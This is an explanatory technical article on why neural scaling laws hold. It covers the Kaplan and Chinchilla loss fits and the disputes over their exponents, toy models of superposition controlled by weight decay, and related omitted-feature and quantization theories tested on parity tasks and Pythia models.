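# Superposition as an explanation of neural scaling laws

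## Scaling laws, features and superposition

A neural scaling law is an empirical rule that a neural network's prediction error falls as a power of its size, the amount of training data, or the computation spent on training. Large language models follow such rules over many orders of magnitude, and developers use them to forecast a model's performance before training it. Nobody has settled why the rules hold. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) proposes that much of the benefit of size comes from how a network stores what it represents. On this account, a network represents far more items than its internal space has dimensions, so the items interfere with one another, and the interference weakens as the number of dimensions grows.

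### A power law with a floor

A language model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Its loss is the average, over many tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. A loss of 1.8, with natural logarithms, corresponds to a typical probability of about one in six for the right token. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because several continuations of most sentences are possible. That remainder is the floor, and the part above it is the reducible loss. As a function of the number of trained weights, or parameters, N, the law reads

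L(N) = L∞ + A / N^α_N

where L∞ is the floor, A a constant and α_N the parameter exponent. Subtract the floor and take logarithms of both sides, and the result is a straight line: log(L − L∞) = log A − α_N log N. The exponent is therefore the steepness of the line on a plot with two logarithmic axes.

Each doubling of N multiplies the reducible loss by 2^−α_N, whatever the model's starting size. When α_N is 1, doubling the model's size halves the reducible loss. When α_N is 0.1, doubling the size cuts the reducible loss by only about 7%, and halving the loss requires a model roughly a thousand times larger.

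### The two standard fits

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. When data were plentiful, the loss followed L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters and N_c is about 8.8 × 10¹³, so doubling the parameters multiplied the whole loss by 0.95. Under this formula, the loss approaches zero as N grows. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the loss must level off above zero, because natural language has some entropy, but they saw no sign of this in their models.

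Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a different form to more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters. The field calls it the Chinchilla law, after the model they built on its advice:

L(N, D) = L∞ + A / N^α_N + B / D^β

Here D is the number of training tokens. The first term represents the entropy of text, the second the extra loss of a perfectly trained network with only N parameters, and the third the extra loss from finite training on a finite sample. A theory of how loss depends on model size has to explain the second term. The fitted exponent for that term was 0.339, more than four times Kaplan's figure, and the fitted value of the first term was 1.69.

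*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found flaws in the fit after recovering 240 of the data points from the colours and positions of dots in a published figure and refitting the same formula. The original optimiser had stopped too early, and the original paper had rounded its constants enough to make its predictions inaccurate. The corrections significantly changed the floor (to 1.82) and the exponent for training tokens, but barely changed the parameter exponent, which was 0.348 with a standard error of 0.02. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), a fit to another web corpus, C4, gave 0.353, assuming the two exponents are equal.

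### What moves the exponent

Much of the gap between 0.076 and 0.34 comes from choosing whether to fit a floor and which parameters to count.

If the loss has a floor, the local steepness of a log-log plot of total loss against parameter count is the true exponent times the reducible share of the loss, α_N (L − L∞)/L. With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues and unlimited data, this is about 0.17 at ten million parameters, 0.11 at a hundred million and 0.06 at a billion. A fit that omits the floor therefore gives too small an exponent. The plotted curve should also bend visibly, but Kaplan's looked straight.

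The rest of the explanation is how the parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, the tables that assign a vector to each token and position, because the trend looked cleaner without them. Hoffmann and colleagues counted everything. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) found that the total count is close to N + 47,491 × N^(1/3), where N excludes the embeddings. In a very small network the embeddings make up nearly all of the total, so a tenfold increase in the other parameters only about doubles the total. This flattens the loss curve at the same end where the missing floor would steepen it. With both effects included, the steepness stays between about 0.08 and 0.10 from a thousand to a hundred million non-embedding parameters, then drops towards 0.055 at a billion. A law with an exponent of 0.348 therefore produces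 a nearly straight line over most of that range, with a slope close to Kaplan's.

Pearce and Song ran this kind of check on the relation between loss and training compute, where Kaplan had reported an exponent of 0.057 and the Chinchilla constants imply 0.155 to 0.178. They used the Chinchilla law to simulate training curves for 20 models in Kaplan's size range, counting parameters as Kaplan had. They then fitted Kaplan's formula, which has no loss floor, to these curves and got an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069. Differences in data and training schedule may account for some of the remaining gap from 0.057.

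In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that three interpretations of Chinchilla's parameter counts differ by up to 15%, but that the choice between them hardly matters. Multiplying every count by the same factor shifts the fitted line sideways without changing its slope, whereas adding a constant changes the slope because the constant is large relative to a small model and negligible relative to a big one. When they added or subtracted up to about 40 million parameters (the smallest model had 42 million), the fitted exponent ranged from 0.199 to 0.481.

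The form of the equation matters as well. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, fitted the Chinchilla law to two newer sets of training runs, one called Farseer and one of their own, and obtained exponents of 0.27 and 0.34. They then let model size and data interact, by raising the sum of the two reducible terms to a further power k:

L(N, D) = L∞ + (A / N^a + B / D^b)^k

This version predicted held-out runs better. On the largest runs in their own set, the average error fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. With unlimited data, the size term becomes proportional to 1/N^(ak), so the exponent to compare with Chinchilla's is ak, which is about 0.13 on Farseer and 0.23 on their own runs. The fitted floors were also lower. On the original Chinchilla measurements, the interaction was much weaker and the extra exponent helped little.

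| Fit | Parameter exponent | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | none fitted |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.339 | 1.69 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, same runs | 0.348 | 1.82 |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer runs, Chinchilla form | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| The same runs, with interaction | about 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Videau and colleagues, own runs, Chinchilla form | 0.34 | 1.75 |
| The same runs, with interaction | about 0.23 | 1.14 |

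Floors depend on the text and on how the loss is measured, so they are comparable only within one set of runs. A floor of 0.03 does not mean that the text is almost perfectly predictable. Videau and colleagues point out that none of their runs is large enough for the loss to level off, so the data determine the sum of a constant and a slowly falling term, but not how much each contributes.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, searched for versions of the Chinchilla law that fit four published sets of runs at least as well as the answer from the standard procedure. When extrapolated to 300 times the largest training compute, the most extreme versions gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of that spread comes from poor optimisation in the standard procedure, but on synthetic data two fits within 1% of the best possible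 one still differed by a factor of 75. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem. Chinchilla's exponent of 0.34 is therefore fairly weak evidence for a theory that predicts, say, one third.

### Width, depth and the hidden state

A Transformer represents each input token as a list of m numbers, the hidden state, and each of its ℓ layers in turn adds something to this list. The model's width is m and its depth is ℓ. In the standard design, each layer has about 4m² weights for attention, which moves information between tokens, and 8m² for a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The model therefore has N ≈ 12m²ℓ weights, excluding the embeddings, so N is proportional to the depth and to the square of the width.

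Kaplan and colleagues found that, at a fixed parameter count N, a network's shape has little effect on its loss. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 had a loss within 3% of that of a model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. This counts against any theory that attributes the loss to width alone, though 3% of the total loss is a larger share of the reducible part.

There is still a simple reason to suspect that width matters. After the last layer, a matrix called the language-model head converts the hidden state into scores for the next token. It has one row of m numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's score is the dot product of its row with the hidden state (the sum of the products of their matching entries). Kaplan's vocabulary had 50,257 tokens. At a width of 1,600, that is about 31 rows per dimension, but a 1,600-dimensional space has room for only 1,600 directions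 at right angles to each other. Liu and colleagues argue that fitting so many rows into so few dimensions must reduce accuracy, and more so if the model also has to represent concepts more abstract than tokens.

### Features as directions

Features are the things a model represents. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered several definitions and used "feature" to mean a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They conceded that this definition is slightly circular. The important claim for scaling is that each feature corresponds to a direction in the hidden space, and that when several features are present, the hidden state is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. The familiar evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman"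 lands near "queen".

The dot product of the hidden state with a feature's direction gives a reading of that feature. In three dimensions, three features can lie along the three perpendicular axes. The dot product of any two of these directions is zero, so the reading of one feature is the same whether or not the other two are present.

Suppose there are now six features but still only three dimensions. One option is to give each of the three most frequent features its own axis and leave the other three without a direction. The other is to store all six in directions that are not perpendicular. The most even arrangement uses the six lines that join opposite corners of a regular icosahedron, where every pair of directions has a dot product with an absolute value of about 0.447. By the geometric bound that Liu and colleagues use, no six unit vectors in three dimensions can have a smaller maximum.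 If one feature is present at strength 1, each of the five absent features then gives a reading of about 0.447 in absolute value instead of zero.

A network uses superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions, by giving them overlapping directions. The overlap of two features is the dot product of their directions, and the disturbance it causes is called interference. Interference is usually weaker than three-dimensional pictures suggest, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Sparsity also limits the harm from interference. If two features each appear independently in one input out of a hundred, they appear together in only one out of ten thousand. When just one is present, the network can filter out a faint false reading of the other by ignoring everything below a threshold. Elhage and colleagues trained a small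 network to store five features in two dimensions. It kept only two when the features were usually present, but kept all five, arranged in a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time.

### Zipf's law and the open question

Features also differ in how often they occur, as words do. According to Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1/rank, so the second most common word appears about half as often as the first, and the hundredth about a hundredth as often. The more general form is 1/rank^α, where a larger data exponent α means a steeper drop. The tail is heavy, so in an idealised vocabulary of 50,000 words with α = 1, the words beyond the thousand most common still make up 34% of all text, and those beyond the two thousand most common make up 28%. The claim that the features inside a language model follow the same curve as its words is an assumption, though a natural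 one.

Most earlier explanations trace the power law in the loss to a power law in the data. Liu and colleagues observe that the exponents these explanations predict depend sensitively on the details of the data. We still need to explain why the reducible loss follows a power law at all, rather than falling exponentially or in steps, and what sets the exponent. In particular, we need to explain why the loss of real language models falls roughly in inverse proportion to their width, as Liu and colleagues report.

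The candidate explanations attribute a small model's error to different causes. The model may store only the most frequent features, so that its loss comes from the ones it leaves out. It may instead store every feature in overlapping directions, so that its loss comes from interference between them, which shrinks as added dimensions let the directions spread apart. Or the error may come from coarse resolution, because the data lie on a curved surface and a model with few parameters can only approximate the right answers over large patches of it.

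## The toy model and how its superposition is controlled

Testing these explanations against each other requires a network whose features, frequencies and stored directions are all known. Nobody knows all of these for a language model, so Liu and colleagues adapted a much simpler network that Elhage and colleagues had built to study superposition. The network compresses a long list of numbers into a short one and is trained to reconstruct the original.

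### Squeezing and restoring

Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. The number for feature i is

x_i = u_i v_i

where u_i is 1 with probability p_i and 0 otherwise, and v_i is a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. All the draws are independent. Feature 1 is the most frequent and feature n the rarest. The sum of all the p_i is the activation density E, the average number of features active in one input.

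The network consists of a weight matrix W, with n rows and m columns, and a list b of n biases. Row W_i is the direction of feature i, and m is much smaller than n. Two steps turn the input into an output y:

h = Wᵀx

y = ReLU(Wh + b)

The first step forms the hidden state h as a weighted sum of the active features' directions. The second takes a reading of every feature from h, adds the bias and replaces any negative result with zero, which is all that the function ReLU does. For a single feature the two steps together give

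y_i = ReLU(‖W_i‖² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i · W_j) x_j + b_i)

where ‖W_i‖ is the length of the row. If that length is 1, the first term is exactly x_i. The sum that follows it is the interference from the other active features. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the loss L, the average over inputs of Σ_i (y_i − x_i)². Since the average of v² is 4/3, a network that always output zero would have a loss of 4E/3.

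*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) calls this combination of a ReLU output and squared error the mainstream approach to the subject. The 2022 version used different data. Elhage and colleagues mostly made all features equally frequent and drew their strengths between 0 and 1. They also gave some errors more weight in the loss than others. Liu and colleagues dropped this weighting and varied the frequencies so that the features could follow a curve like Zipf's law.

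### What it leaves out of a language model

Liu and colleagues' conference slides compare the features to tokens and an input to a sentence. In this analogy, multiplying by Wᵀ corresponds to a language model's embedding table, multiplying by W corresponds to its language-model head, and m corresponds to its width. The toy model uses the same matrix for both steps. Elhage and colleagues chose this design partly because it makes clear which direction represents each feature.

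Unlike a language model, the toy model has no Transformer layers between those two matrices, and it is trained to reconstruct its own input rather than predict the next token. Its error therefore comes only from representing the input in too few dimensions, not from processing text badly. All of its loss is reducible, because it could reconstruct every input perfectly if m equaled n.

The toy model also uses a different loss function from language models, which turn scores into probabilities with softmax and then compute cross-entropy, the negative log probability described earlier. Liu and colleagues argue that replacing these with ReLU and squared error does not affect how the loss scales with width. The toy model also simplifies by treating features as independent, whereas certain words in real sentences tend to appear together.

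### Two features in one dimension

The smallest interesting case has two features, each active with probability p, and a hidden state of just one number. The network could reserve that number for one feature and drop the other. Or it could store both, with W_1 = +1, W_2 = −1 and no bias, so that

y_1 = ReLU(x_1 − x_2) and y_2 = ReLU(x_2 − x_1)

If only feature 1 is active, at strength v, then y_1 = v and y_2 = ReLU(−v) = 0. Both outputs are correct. Errors arise only when both features are active at once. With strengths of 1.5 and 0.5, for example, the outputs are 1 and 0, so each falls short by 0.5. In general each output falls short by the smaller of the two strengths, and the squared error is twice the square of that smaller strength. For two uniform draws between 0 and 2, the square of the smaller one averages 2/3. Both features are active with probability p², so the loss is

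L_shared = p² × 2 × 2/3 = 4p²/3

Dropping one feature costs its average squared value:

L_dropped = p × 4/3 = 4p/3

(The network can reduce this to 4p/3 − p² by always outputting the dropped feature's average, which makes little difference when p is small.) Sharing therefore reduces the loss by a factor of about 1/p. At p = 0.01, the loss is 0.00013 with sharing and 0.0133 with dropping. The advantage disappears only for features active more than about 57% of the time.

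Sparsity favours sharing because a dropped feature causes an error every time it occurs, while a shared one causes an error only when its partner occurs too. If the two features have different frequencies, sharing gives a loss of 4p_1p_2/3, which is p_1 times the loss from dropping feature 2. Because this ratio does not depend on how rare feature 2 is, rarity alone is no reason to drop a feature, although storing a very rare one reduces the loss very little in absolute terms.

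The result depends on the features being independent. Two features that never occur together can share a dimension with no loss, but if they always occur together, sharing gives a loss of 4p/3, the same as dropping one. The result also depends on the ReLU. Without it, an active feature with value v would make its absent partner read as −v, and the loss would be 8p/3, twice the loss from dropping one. Elhage and colleagues note that a purely linear network never gains from representing more features than it has dimensions.

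They also trained such networks, with two features and one dimension, over a grid of sparsities and relative importances, ten networks at each point. The networks either ignored one feature or stored the two in opposite directions, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes, much as a calculation of the losses had predicted. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) extends the argument to any width. It starts from m features on m perpendicular axes and adds one more, pointing opposite to an existing one. The addition lowers the loss by an amount of order p and raises it by an amount of order p². When features are rare and independent, storing exactly m of them without overlap is therefore never the best arrangement.

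Opposite pairs can accommodate only 2m features. With more features, some overlaps must be positive, and ReLU alone does not remove the positive false readings they produce, but a negative bias can shrink them. For example, when five features form a pentagon in two dimensions, neighbouring directions overlap by about 0.31. One feature active at strength 1 then produces a false reading of 0.31 for each of its two neighbours, and a total squared error of 0.19. A bias of −0.2 on every feature reduces the false readings to 0.11 and the true one to 0.8, and the squared error falls to about 0.06.

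### Weight decay as a control

A network normally uses more superposition when the features in its data are sparser or closer to equal in frequency. Changing the data exponent α could therefore alter the loss both directly and by changing the amount of superposition. To separate these effects, Liu and colleagues needed a way to vary α and superposition independently.

They used weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks all weights slightly at every step. Alongside the usual correction from the loss, their optimiser (a modified version of the standard AdamW) changes each row as follows:

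for γ ≥ 0: W_i ← W_i − ηγ W_i

for γ < 0: W_i ← W_i − ηγ W_i (1/‖W_i‖ − 1)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and γ is the strength of the decay. At each step, a positive γ multiplies the row's length by 1 − ηγ. When γ is negative, the second formula closes a fraction η|γ| of the gap between the length and 1, because the first formula would lengthen every row without limit. If η|γ| is 0.01, a row of length 0.2 shrinks to 0.198 under positive decay and grows to 0.208 under negative decay. A row longer than 1 shrinks in both cases.

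A simplified calculation shows why positive decay removes the rare features first. Replace the decay with a penalty of λ‖W_i‖² added to the loss, and consider a feature that has a dimension to itself. Its contribution to the total is

(4p/3)(1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + λ‖W_i‖²

This is smallest when ‖W_i‖² = 1 − 3λ/(8p), or when the row is zero if that quantity is negative. A feature keeps a direction only if its probability exceeds 3λ/8, because the penalty is the same for every row, while the benefit of a row is proportional to how often its feature occurs. With λ = 0.001, the cutoff is about one input in 2,700. AdamW rescales the gradients and applies decay separately from them, so the cutoff is not exact for the real experiments. Still, the calculation fits Liu and colleagues' observation that when decay is too strong, a network may keep fewer than m features even though it has room for more.

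To measure the result, they counted the rows longer than one half:

φ½ = (number of rows with ‖W_i‖ > 1/2) / n

The choice of one half as the threshold matters little, because the trained rows cluster near lengths of 0 and 1. In a network with 1,000 features and a width of 100, storing one feature per dimension gives φ½ = 0.1, and storing all of them gives φ½ = 1. Liu and colleagues call superposition weak when φ½ is close to m/n and strong when it is close to 1. φ½ does not measure the angles between directions, but whenever it exceeds m/n, some of the directions it counts must overlap.

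### The experiments

Liu and colleagues trained two sets of networks.

| | Large networks | Small networks |
|---|---|---|
| Features (n) | 10,240 | 1,000 |
| Widths (m) | 8 to 1,024 | six values from 10 to 100 |
| Feature frequencies | exponential, power-law (α = 1.2) and linear decline | power laws with 17 values of α from 0 to 2 |
| Decay (γ) | −1 and 0.1 | ten values from −1 to 1 |

The large networks show whether the loss follows a power law even when the feature frequencies do not. The small ones, trained at 1,020 combinations of width, data exponent and decay, show how the width exponent changes with α and γ. Training lasted 20,000 to 80,000 steps, with 2,048 to 8,192 newly generated inputs at each step. No network ran short of data, so the loss that remained after training levelled off came from the limited width and how the network used it.

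In the small networks, the activation density was normally 1. At that density, with α = 0, each feature is active in one input out of a thousand, and more than a third of inputs contain no active feature. With α = 1, the most frequent feature is active in 13% of inputs and the rarest in about one out of 7,500. With α = 2, the most frequent feature is active in 61% of inputs, which is too often for the sparsity argument to apply to it. The small networks are also less able to establish a power law than the large ones, because each of their exponents comes from six widths spanning a factor of ten, while the large networks cover a 128-fold range of widths.

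Weight decay controlled superposition effectively. At a width of 39, for example, sufficiently negative values of γ brought φ½ close to 1 over the whole range of α, and large positive values brought it down towards m/n. The effect of a given γ depended on network size, however. Small networks came closest to the ideal of m perfectly stored features at γ near 0.5, while large networks were already in weak superposition at 0.1.

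### Whether a forced regime is informative

Both formulas multiply a row by a number, so they change its length but not its direction. The angles between the features come from minimising the loss. The 1/m law that Liu and colleagues report for strong superposition is therefore not built into the decay rule, and rows of length 1 could still have been arranged badly. A critic could object that these networks store all their features only because the optimiser makes them do so, but this matters less for how the loss scales.

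The experiments are therefore good evidence of how loss falls with width when a network stores all its features, but they cannot show that a network trained without this control would store them all. Strong superposition is still the less artificial of the two settings, because networks with stronger superposition had lower loss at the same width. The pull towards length 1 therefore moved them towards better solutions. The calculation by Guo and colleagues suggests the same, since it rules out the ideal form of weak superposition as an optimum for sparse, independent features. But the optimum does not necessarily store every feature. In the same toy model, Guo and colleagues found that narrow networks leave some features out even when all are equally frequent.

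This control is harder to carry over to language models. Developers usually train them with positive weight decay, which suppresses superposition in the toy model, but Liu and colleagues conclude that language models are strongly superposed. Both findings can hold because the same value of γ need not have the same effect under a different loss and architecture. For the same reason, we cannot infer a language model's regime from the sign of its weight decay. Liu and colleagues say they did not study why language models are strongly superposed. They suggest that the sparsity of language may be one reason, and their slides add that softmax is good at correcting errors, which would make overlaps less harmful.

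Liu and colleagues also point to nGPT, a Transformer design that fixes hidden states and the rows of weight matrices at length 1. Negative decay encourages something similar in the toy model. nGPT performs better than the standard design, which would make sense if superposition helps. But they caution that such gains may come from a smaller constant in front of the power law, with the exponent unchanged.

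## Loss from omitted features: weak superposition and the quantization theory

Suppose a network stores its m most frequent features perfectly, one per dimension, and leaves out all the others. This is the ideal form of weak superposition, and its loss is easy to calculate. The stored features cause no error, and each omitted one costs 4p_i/3, as in the two-feature example, so

L = (4/3) Σ_{i>m} p_i

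The loss is 4/3 times the average number of omitted features in an input. A wider network moves the cut-off further down the list. How much this reduces the loss depends entirely on how feature frequencies fall beyond the cut-off.

### From frequencies to an exponent

Let p_i be proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1 and far more features than dimensions. An integral then approximates the sum:

Σ_{i>m} 1/i^α ≈ ∫_m^∞ x^−α dx = m^−(α−1) / (α − 1)

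The loss is therefore proportional to 1/m^(α−1), and the width exponent is

α_m = α − 1

The exponent is one less than α because the omitted features are rare but numerous. Near the cut-off, each feature has a frequency proportional to m^−α, and on the order of m features have about that frequency.

With α = 1.5 and an average of one active feature per input, the loss is about 1.02/√m. A network of width 100 has a loss of 0.102, and one of width 400 has 0.051, so quadrupling the width halves the loss. α would have to be 2 for the loss to fall in inverse proportion to width, as Liu and colleagues report for language models.

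At α = 1 the power law disappears. The sum of 1/i from m to n is about ln(n/m), which gives

L ≈ (4E/3) ln(n/m) / ln n

When α is 1, each doubling of the width subtracts a fixed amount from the loss instead of dividing it by a fixed factor. In the idealised vocabulary of 50,000 words, each doubling of the cut-off reduces the share of text left out by about six percentage points. On logarithmic axes this curve bends downwards, with a local slope of 1/ln(n/m), which is 0.26 at a cut-off of 1,000 and 0.62 at 10,000. When α is below 1, most of the total frequency lies far down the list, and the loss hardly falls until m is a sizeable fraction of n. This is a problem for the omission account of language models, because token frequencies in real text follow a curve with α close to 1.

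The formula α_m = α − 1 also assumes infinitely many features. If the number is finite, the tail of omitted features is finite too, and the loss falls faster as width grows. With 1,000 features and α = 1.5, the exact sum has an average exponent of 0.61 between widths of 10 and 100, instead of 0.5. The correction is negligible at α = 2 (1.02 instead of 1) but large at α = 1.2 (0.41 instead of 0.2).

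### What the trained networks did

Trained networks do not always fill every dimension, so Liu and colleagues replaced m in the sum with φ½n, the number of features each network actually stored. For the small networks with positive weight decay, the result closely matched the measured loss. The measured values were slightly higher, which Liu and colleagues attributed to networks storing a few features outside the most frequent φ½n. Under strong superposition, φ½ is close to 1, so the same formula predicts almost no loss. Those networks still had some loss, which must therefore come from something other than omitted features.

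The exponent is a harder test, because it requires the number of stored features to grow in proportion to the width. To find the networks closest to the ideal, Liu and colleagues compared WWᵀ, the matrix of dot products between all pairs of rows, with the matrix that perfect storage of the first m features would give. For each combination of α and weight decay, they recorded the worst mismatch among the six widths, then kept the nine combinations where it was smallest. All nine had α above 1, and their fitted exponents were close to α − 1. They chose the combinations using the weights, not the losses, so the selection did not guarantee this agreement. Networks with only 1,000 features should still depart somewhat from α − 1, for the reason just given.

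With stronger decay (γ near 1), which leaves dimensions unused, the number of stored features in some cases stopped growing with width, and the loss then did not follow a power law even when the frequencies did. Under weak superposition, a power-law loss therefore requires both power-law feature frequencies and a number of stored features that keeps pace with width.

The large networks, with 10,240 features, show what happens without the first regularity. When frequencies fall exponentially, as e^(−i/400), the omitted share of the total frequency is about e^(−m/400), which is 98% at a width of 8 and 8% at a width of 1,024. The local slope on logarithmic axes is m/400, which rises from 0.02 to 2.6 over that range. When frequencies fall linearly to zero, the omitted share is (1 − m/n)², which is still 81% at the largest width. Neither curve is close to a power law, and Liu and colleagues found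 that straight lines fitted the measured losses poorly in both cases. With α = 1.2, a straight line fitted well, but only after they restricted the fit to the five largest widths. Over those widths, the ideal sum has an average exponent of about 0.4, again about twice α − 1, because 10,240 features are too few for the limiting formula to hold when α is so close to 1.

### Hutter's memorising learner

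The idea that a power law in the loss comes from an unlearned tail predates the work on superposition. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, used it to explain how error falls with the amount of training data. He argued that the error of ordinary models with a fixed number of parameters falls as the data size to the power −1/2 or −1, whereas the exponents observed for neural networks are smaller than 1/2 in magnitude. He concluded that an explanation needs data of unbounded complexity, which no finite model can fully capture.

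His toy learner is about as simple as possible. Each example contains a single feature, drawn at random from an endless list, and the feature determines the correct label. The learner memorises every example. It therefore makes an error only on a feature it has never seen, and after D examples its expected error is

Σ_i p_i (1 − p_i)^D

Each term is the probability that feature i is absent from all D training examples and then turns up in the test. The learner has probably seen a feature if its frequency is well above 1/D. When p_i is proportional to 1/i^α, this holds for ranks up to about D^(1/α). Everything beyond that rank is the unlearned tail, and its total frequency is proportional to

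D^−(α−1)/α

(Hutter writes the frequency as 1/i^(α+1), so his α is 1 less than the α used here.) With α = 1.5, the exponent is 1/3, so halving the error takes eight times as much data.

Unlike a network of limited width, the learner still has a power-law error when frequencies fall exponentially. The error is proportional to 1/D because the rank reached grows only with the logarithm of D, and the exponential tail beyond that rank shrinks as 1/D. A power law in data size is therefore weaker evidence about the data than a power law in width would be, although an exponent well below 1 still suggests a heavy tail. Hutter did not claim that his results apply to model size. He showed that a single learning curve becomes noisier relative to its mean as D grows, so a smooth curve requires averaging over many runs.

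### Skills as quanta

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extended this kind of argument to model size and training time. Its basic unit is the quantum, an indivisible piece of knowledge or skill, such as recalling a fact or adding two numbers. The paper makes three assumptions. First, a model has either learned a quantum or not. Second, a well-trained model learns quanta in order of how much they reduce the loss, starting with the most useful. Third, the frequencies with which the quanta are needed for prediction follow a power law.

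Suppose prediction calls on the quantum of rank k with probability p_k proportional to 1/k^α, with α above 1. On the examples that need a given quantum, the average loss is b before the model learns it and a afterwards. A model that has learned the first q quanta then has the loss

L = a + (b − a) Σ_{k>q} p_k

The floor is a, and the reducible loss is proportional to 1/q^(α−1), by the same integral as before. The curve stays close to a power law under some changes to this calculation. For example, if the model's loss without a quantum is −log p_k, which it would get by guessing according to overall frequencies, the formula gains a term with an extra factor of log q.

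The loss also depends on how many quanta a model can learn. Michaud and colleagues assume that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, C, so a model with N parameters has room for N/C quanta. For a limited dataset that the model reads many times, they assume that learning a quantum requires at least τ examples of its use. For training on fresh data, they assume that the number of steps needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency, and that the most frequent quantum takes T steps. These assumptions give the following exponents.

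| What limits learning | Quanta learned | Exponent of the reducible loss | With α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | N/C | α − 1 | 0.50 |
| Training examples (D) | proportional to (D/τ)^(1/α) | (α − 1)/α | 0.33 |
| Training steps (S) | (S/T)^(1/α) | (α − 1)/α | 0.33 |

The data exponent is the same as Hutter's, though the threshold τ makes the curve less noisy than in his model, where a single example is enough. Both exponents depend only on α, so the data exponent must equal α_N/(1 + α_N), which is smaller than the parameter exponent α_N. Michaud and colleagues compared this prediction with exponents from many published studies and judged the evidence too messy to settle whether it holds. Chinchilla's exponents were slightly closer to the predicted relation than to being equal, but Michaud and colleagues used the original data exponent, which Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected.

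### A task made of quanta

To check that the mechanism can work, Michaud and colleagues built a task that satisfies their assumptions. Each input is a string of 600 bits. Exactly one of the first 500 bits is on, and it selects one of 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network has to report whether three particular bits among the last 100 contain an odd or even number of ones. The three bits differ from subtask to subtask, so learning one subtask does not solve another. The frequency of the subtasks falls as 1/rank^1.4.

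"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. The mean loss fell roughly as a power law with parameters, data and training steps. On each subtask, though, the loss stayed flat and then dropped suddenly once the network was large enough or had trained for long enough. The loss dropped roughly in order of subtask frequency, with the most frequent first, and the smooth overall curve was an average over hundreds of subtasks.

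The measured exponents fit the theory less well than this picture suggests. When Michaud and colleagues varied α, the parameter exponent was below α − 1 for small α and above it for large α. The exponent for training steps was always higher than predicted, for example about 0.45 instead of 0.29 at α = 1.4. This is partly because the time to learn a subtask was proportional to 1/p^0.81 instead of 1/p, so rare subtasks took less time than expected. But correcting for this raises the prediction only to about 0.35. Some of the remaining gap may come from the limited number of subtasks, since a finite list steepens this sum just as it does in the toy model of superposition.

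The data exponent was also too high when α was small. Michaud and colleagues suspected this was because they stopped training when the average test loss was lowest, before the networks had learned all the subtasks they could. When they also counted subtasks learned after that point, the number grew approximately as D^(1/α), as predicted. The experiment therefore supports the theory's account of the order of learning and of how smooth curves arise from abrupt ones better than it supports the exact exponents.

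### Looking for quanta in language models

Language has no labels marking its subtasks, so Michaud and colleagues had to test the theory on real models indirectly. They used Pythia, a family of openly available language models from the research group EleutherAI, and measured the loss on each of about ten million tokens. Across the first six models, the mean loss fell as a power law in the number of parameters, with an exponent of 0.083. The seventh and largest model did not fit this trend, and they left it out.

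If each token depended on one quantum, its loss would drop once, at the model size where models learn that quantum. A few tokens showed such a drop, but the loss on most fell gradually over several model sizes, and the losses did not divide into a learned group and an unlearned one. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens depend on many quanta, each of which lowers the loss a little. This may be true, but it makes the theory much harder to refute, because enough small steps can approximate any smooth curve. They acknowledge that it might be simpler to treat scaling as a smooth process, and say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. Even the abrupt drops could be noise, since they had only one training run at each size.

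To look for the quanta themselves, Michaud and colleagues grouped tokens by their gradients. The gradient for a token is the direction in which a small change to the weights would alter the loss on that token most quickly. If two predictions rely on the same part of the network, their gradients should be similar. The researchers took the smallest Pythia model, with 19 million parameters outside its embeddings, and chose 10,000 tokens that it predicted correctly and with confidence. They left out tokens that the model could copy from an earlier occurrence of the same phrase. They measured the angle between every pair of gradients and used these angles to group the tokens with a standard clustering algorithm.

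Many of the clusters made sense. One contained predictions of the next number in a numbered sequence, even though the numbers differed. Most clusters contained predictions of a single token, but those predictions usually also shared a consistent reason.

The theory also predicts cluster sizes. A parameter exponent of 0.083 implies frequencies proportional to 1/rank^1.083. Michaud and colleagues found that cluster size fell roughly as 1/rank^1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000. They considered the two exponents compatible because they estimated the method's uncertainty at 0.2 or more. The same procedure gave an exponent of about 1.1 on the parity task, where the true value was known to be 1.4.

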